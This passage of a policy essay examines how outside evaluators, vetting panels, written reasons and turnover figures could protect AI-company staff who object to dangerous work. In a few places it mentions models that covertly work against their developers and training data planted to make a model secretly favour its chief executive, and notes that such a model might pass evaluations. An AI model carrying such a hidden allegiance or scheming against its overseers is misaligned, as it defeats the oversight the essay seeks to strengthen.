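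Of Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the best chance, under the company's terms, of noticing that a critic is no longer on a project. The others have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish. But the files that would explain the critic's absence may well be privileged, because company lawyers usually oversee leak inquiries and disputed dismissals.

Apollo's terms are worse for an employee who is afraid of her managers. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more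 people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what approved employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

None of these evaluators is responsible for checking how a company treats its staff. They are more likely to find the work that staff might refuse to do, but they could miss the most worrying case, in which the chief executive has secretly arranged for a model to obey him. Apollo is testing whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and such a model might pass.

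The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR's *Updates* lends this some support. It reports two security incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says its researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Keeping architecture off limits is a reasonable compromise for most purposes, but OpenAI's dismissed researchers were worried about new model designs. Letting METR interview staff in private, as it has proposed, would expose fewer technical secrets than showing it the code.

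A court or a congressional committee can demand documents that an evaluator never sees. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its loss of control of AI agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could reveal internal messages about employees who had objected. In October, House Democrats could only ask OpenAI to explain its dismissals, but they will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of the House in January 2027.

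### Independent vetting, written reasons and published turnover

A company could give its vetting decisions to a panel that the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss. The panel would see every vetting case, so it could notice if managers referred critics of the leadership but never supporters with foreign debts. It could also vet the executives. However, it would not see cases where a recruiter rejected an applicant early or a manager moved a researcher in an ordinary reorganisation.

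The panel would need its own staff and some protection from pressure. OpenAI's controlling non-profit is meant to oversee the company, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) warns that it may lack the people and access to do so. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive when the board was reportedly preparing to remove him, but he returned to the job eleven days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors.

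The security objection to such a panel dates back at least to the Egan case, in which the Department of Justice argued in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) that the Board's mission was "not the security of the nation but the protection of employees". A panel of employment lawyers might keep a spy in his job because the evidence was thin. Members with counter-intelligence experience would make that less likely, and security staff could suspend access at once while the panel decided. The suspension would need a time limit, because an indefinite one would itself become a punishment.

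Written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder for a company to change its explanation for a dismissal. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they never received a written explanation, so nobody can compare what the company told them with what it later told reporters. Security officers object that a spy could learn from precise reasons how they caught him. A company could address this as the security clearance system tries to, by giving the employee a summary and the appeal panel the full evidence. But managers who have to write reasons soon learn to write convincing ones, so the panel would also need to see the company's records on other employees.

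Publishing turnover figures for safety and security posts would reveal large purges but not small ones. Suppose a safety team has 40 members and six of them (15%) leave in a normal year. If the leadership removed three critics, about nine people would leave that year. Nine or more would leave by chance about one year in seven, so the figure would be weak evidence of a purge. If the leadership removed ten, about 15 people would leave, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand years. The figures would be more useful if they separated resignations from dismissals, reassignments and lost clearances.

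The same figures could help a rival or a foreign intelligence service find understaffed or unhappy teams. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce that risk, but leaders might need only a few months to carry out a purge. A regulator could receive the figures confidentially in the meantime.

### A cleared researcher who objects

Suppose a safety researcher at a Californian AI developer has a security clearance because the company is adapting a model for the US military. She finds training data that would make the model secretly favour the chief executive's instructions. She tells her manager and then the Defense Department's inspector general. Three weeks later, the company's security office truthfully tells the government that she has used an unapproved messaging app to discuss work. The government suspends her clearance, the company takes her off the project, and two months later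 it dismisses her because it has no unclassified job for her.

Everyone who handled the case after the security office may have acted honestly. Cleared companies must report unfavourable information about their staff. The official who suspended her clearance may never have heard of her complaint, which would make the rule against retaliatory revocation very hard to use. She could contest the security concern at a hearing, but under *Egan* a court could not decide whether using the app justified the suspension.

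She has a better claim against the company. SB 53 probably covers her job, though perhaps not this danger, and California's general whistleblower law covers her report if she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law. A federal law also protects contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing on defence contracts. The timing would help her, but the company would reply, correctly, that it could not employ an uncleared person on classified work. In a 2012 discrimination case against the FBI, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a report to security officials only if the people who made the report knew it was false. If other courts applied that rule to her, she would probably lose this part of her case, because the report about her was accurate.

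As with the OpenAI dismissals, the best evidence of motive would be how the company treated others who had used the same app. An independent vetting panel would have records of that, while she might get them only after a year or two of litigation. Under terms like Apollo's, she could speak freely to an outside assessor only if the company had already approved her for such conversations.

By the time an employee who had reported a danger won in court, the company might have finished training the model she objected to, and the court would most likely award her money. A rule that paused the training until someone outside the company had reviewed her objection would do more to address the danger. It would also let any employee halt expensive work by objecting, so the reviewer would need to be able to reject a weak objection within a few days.
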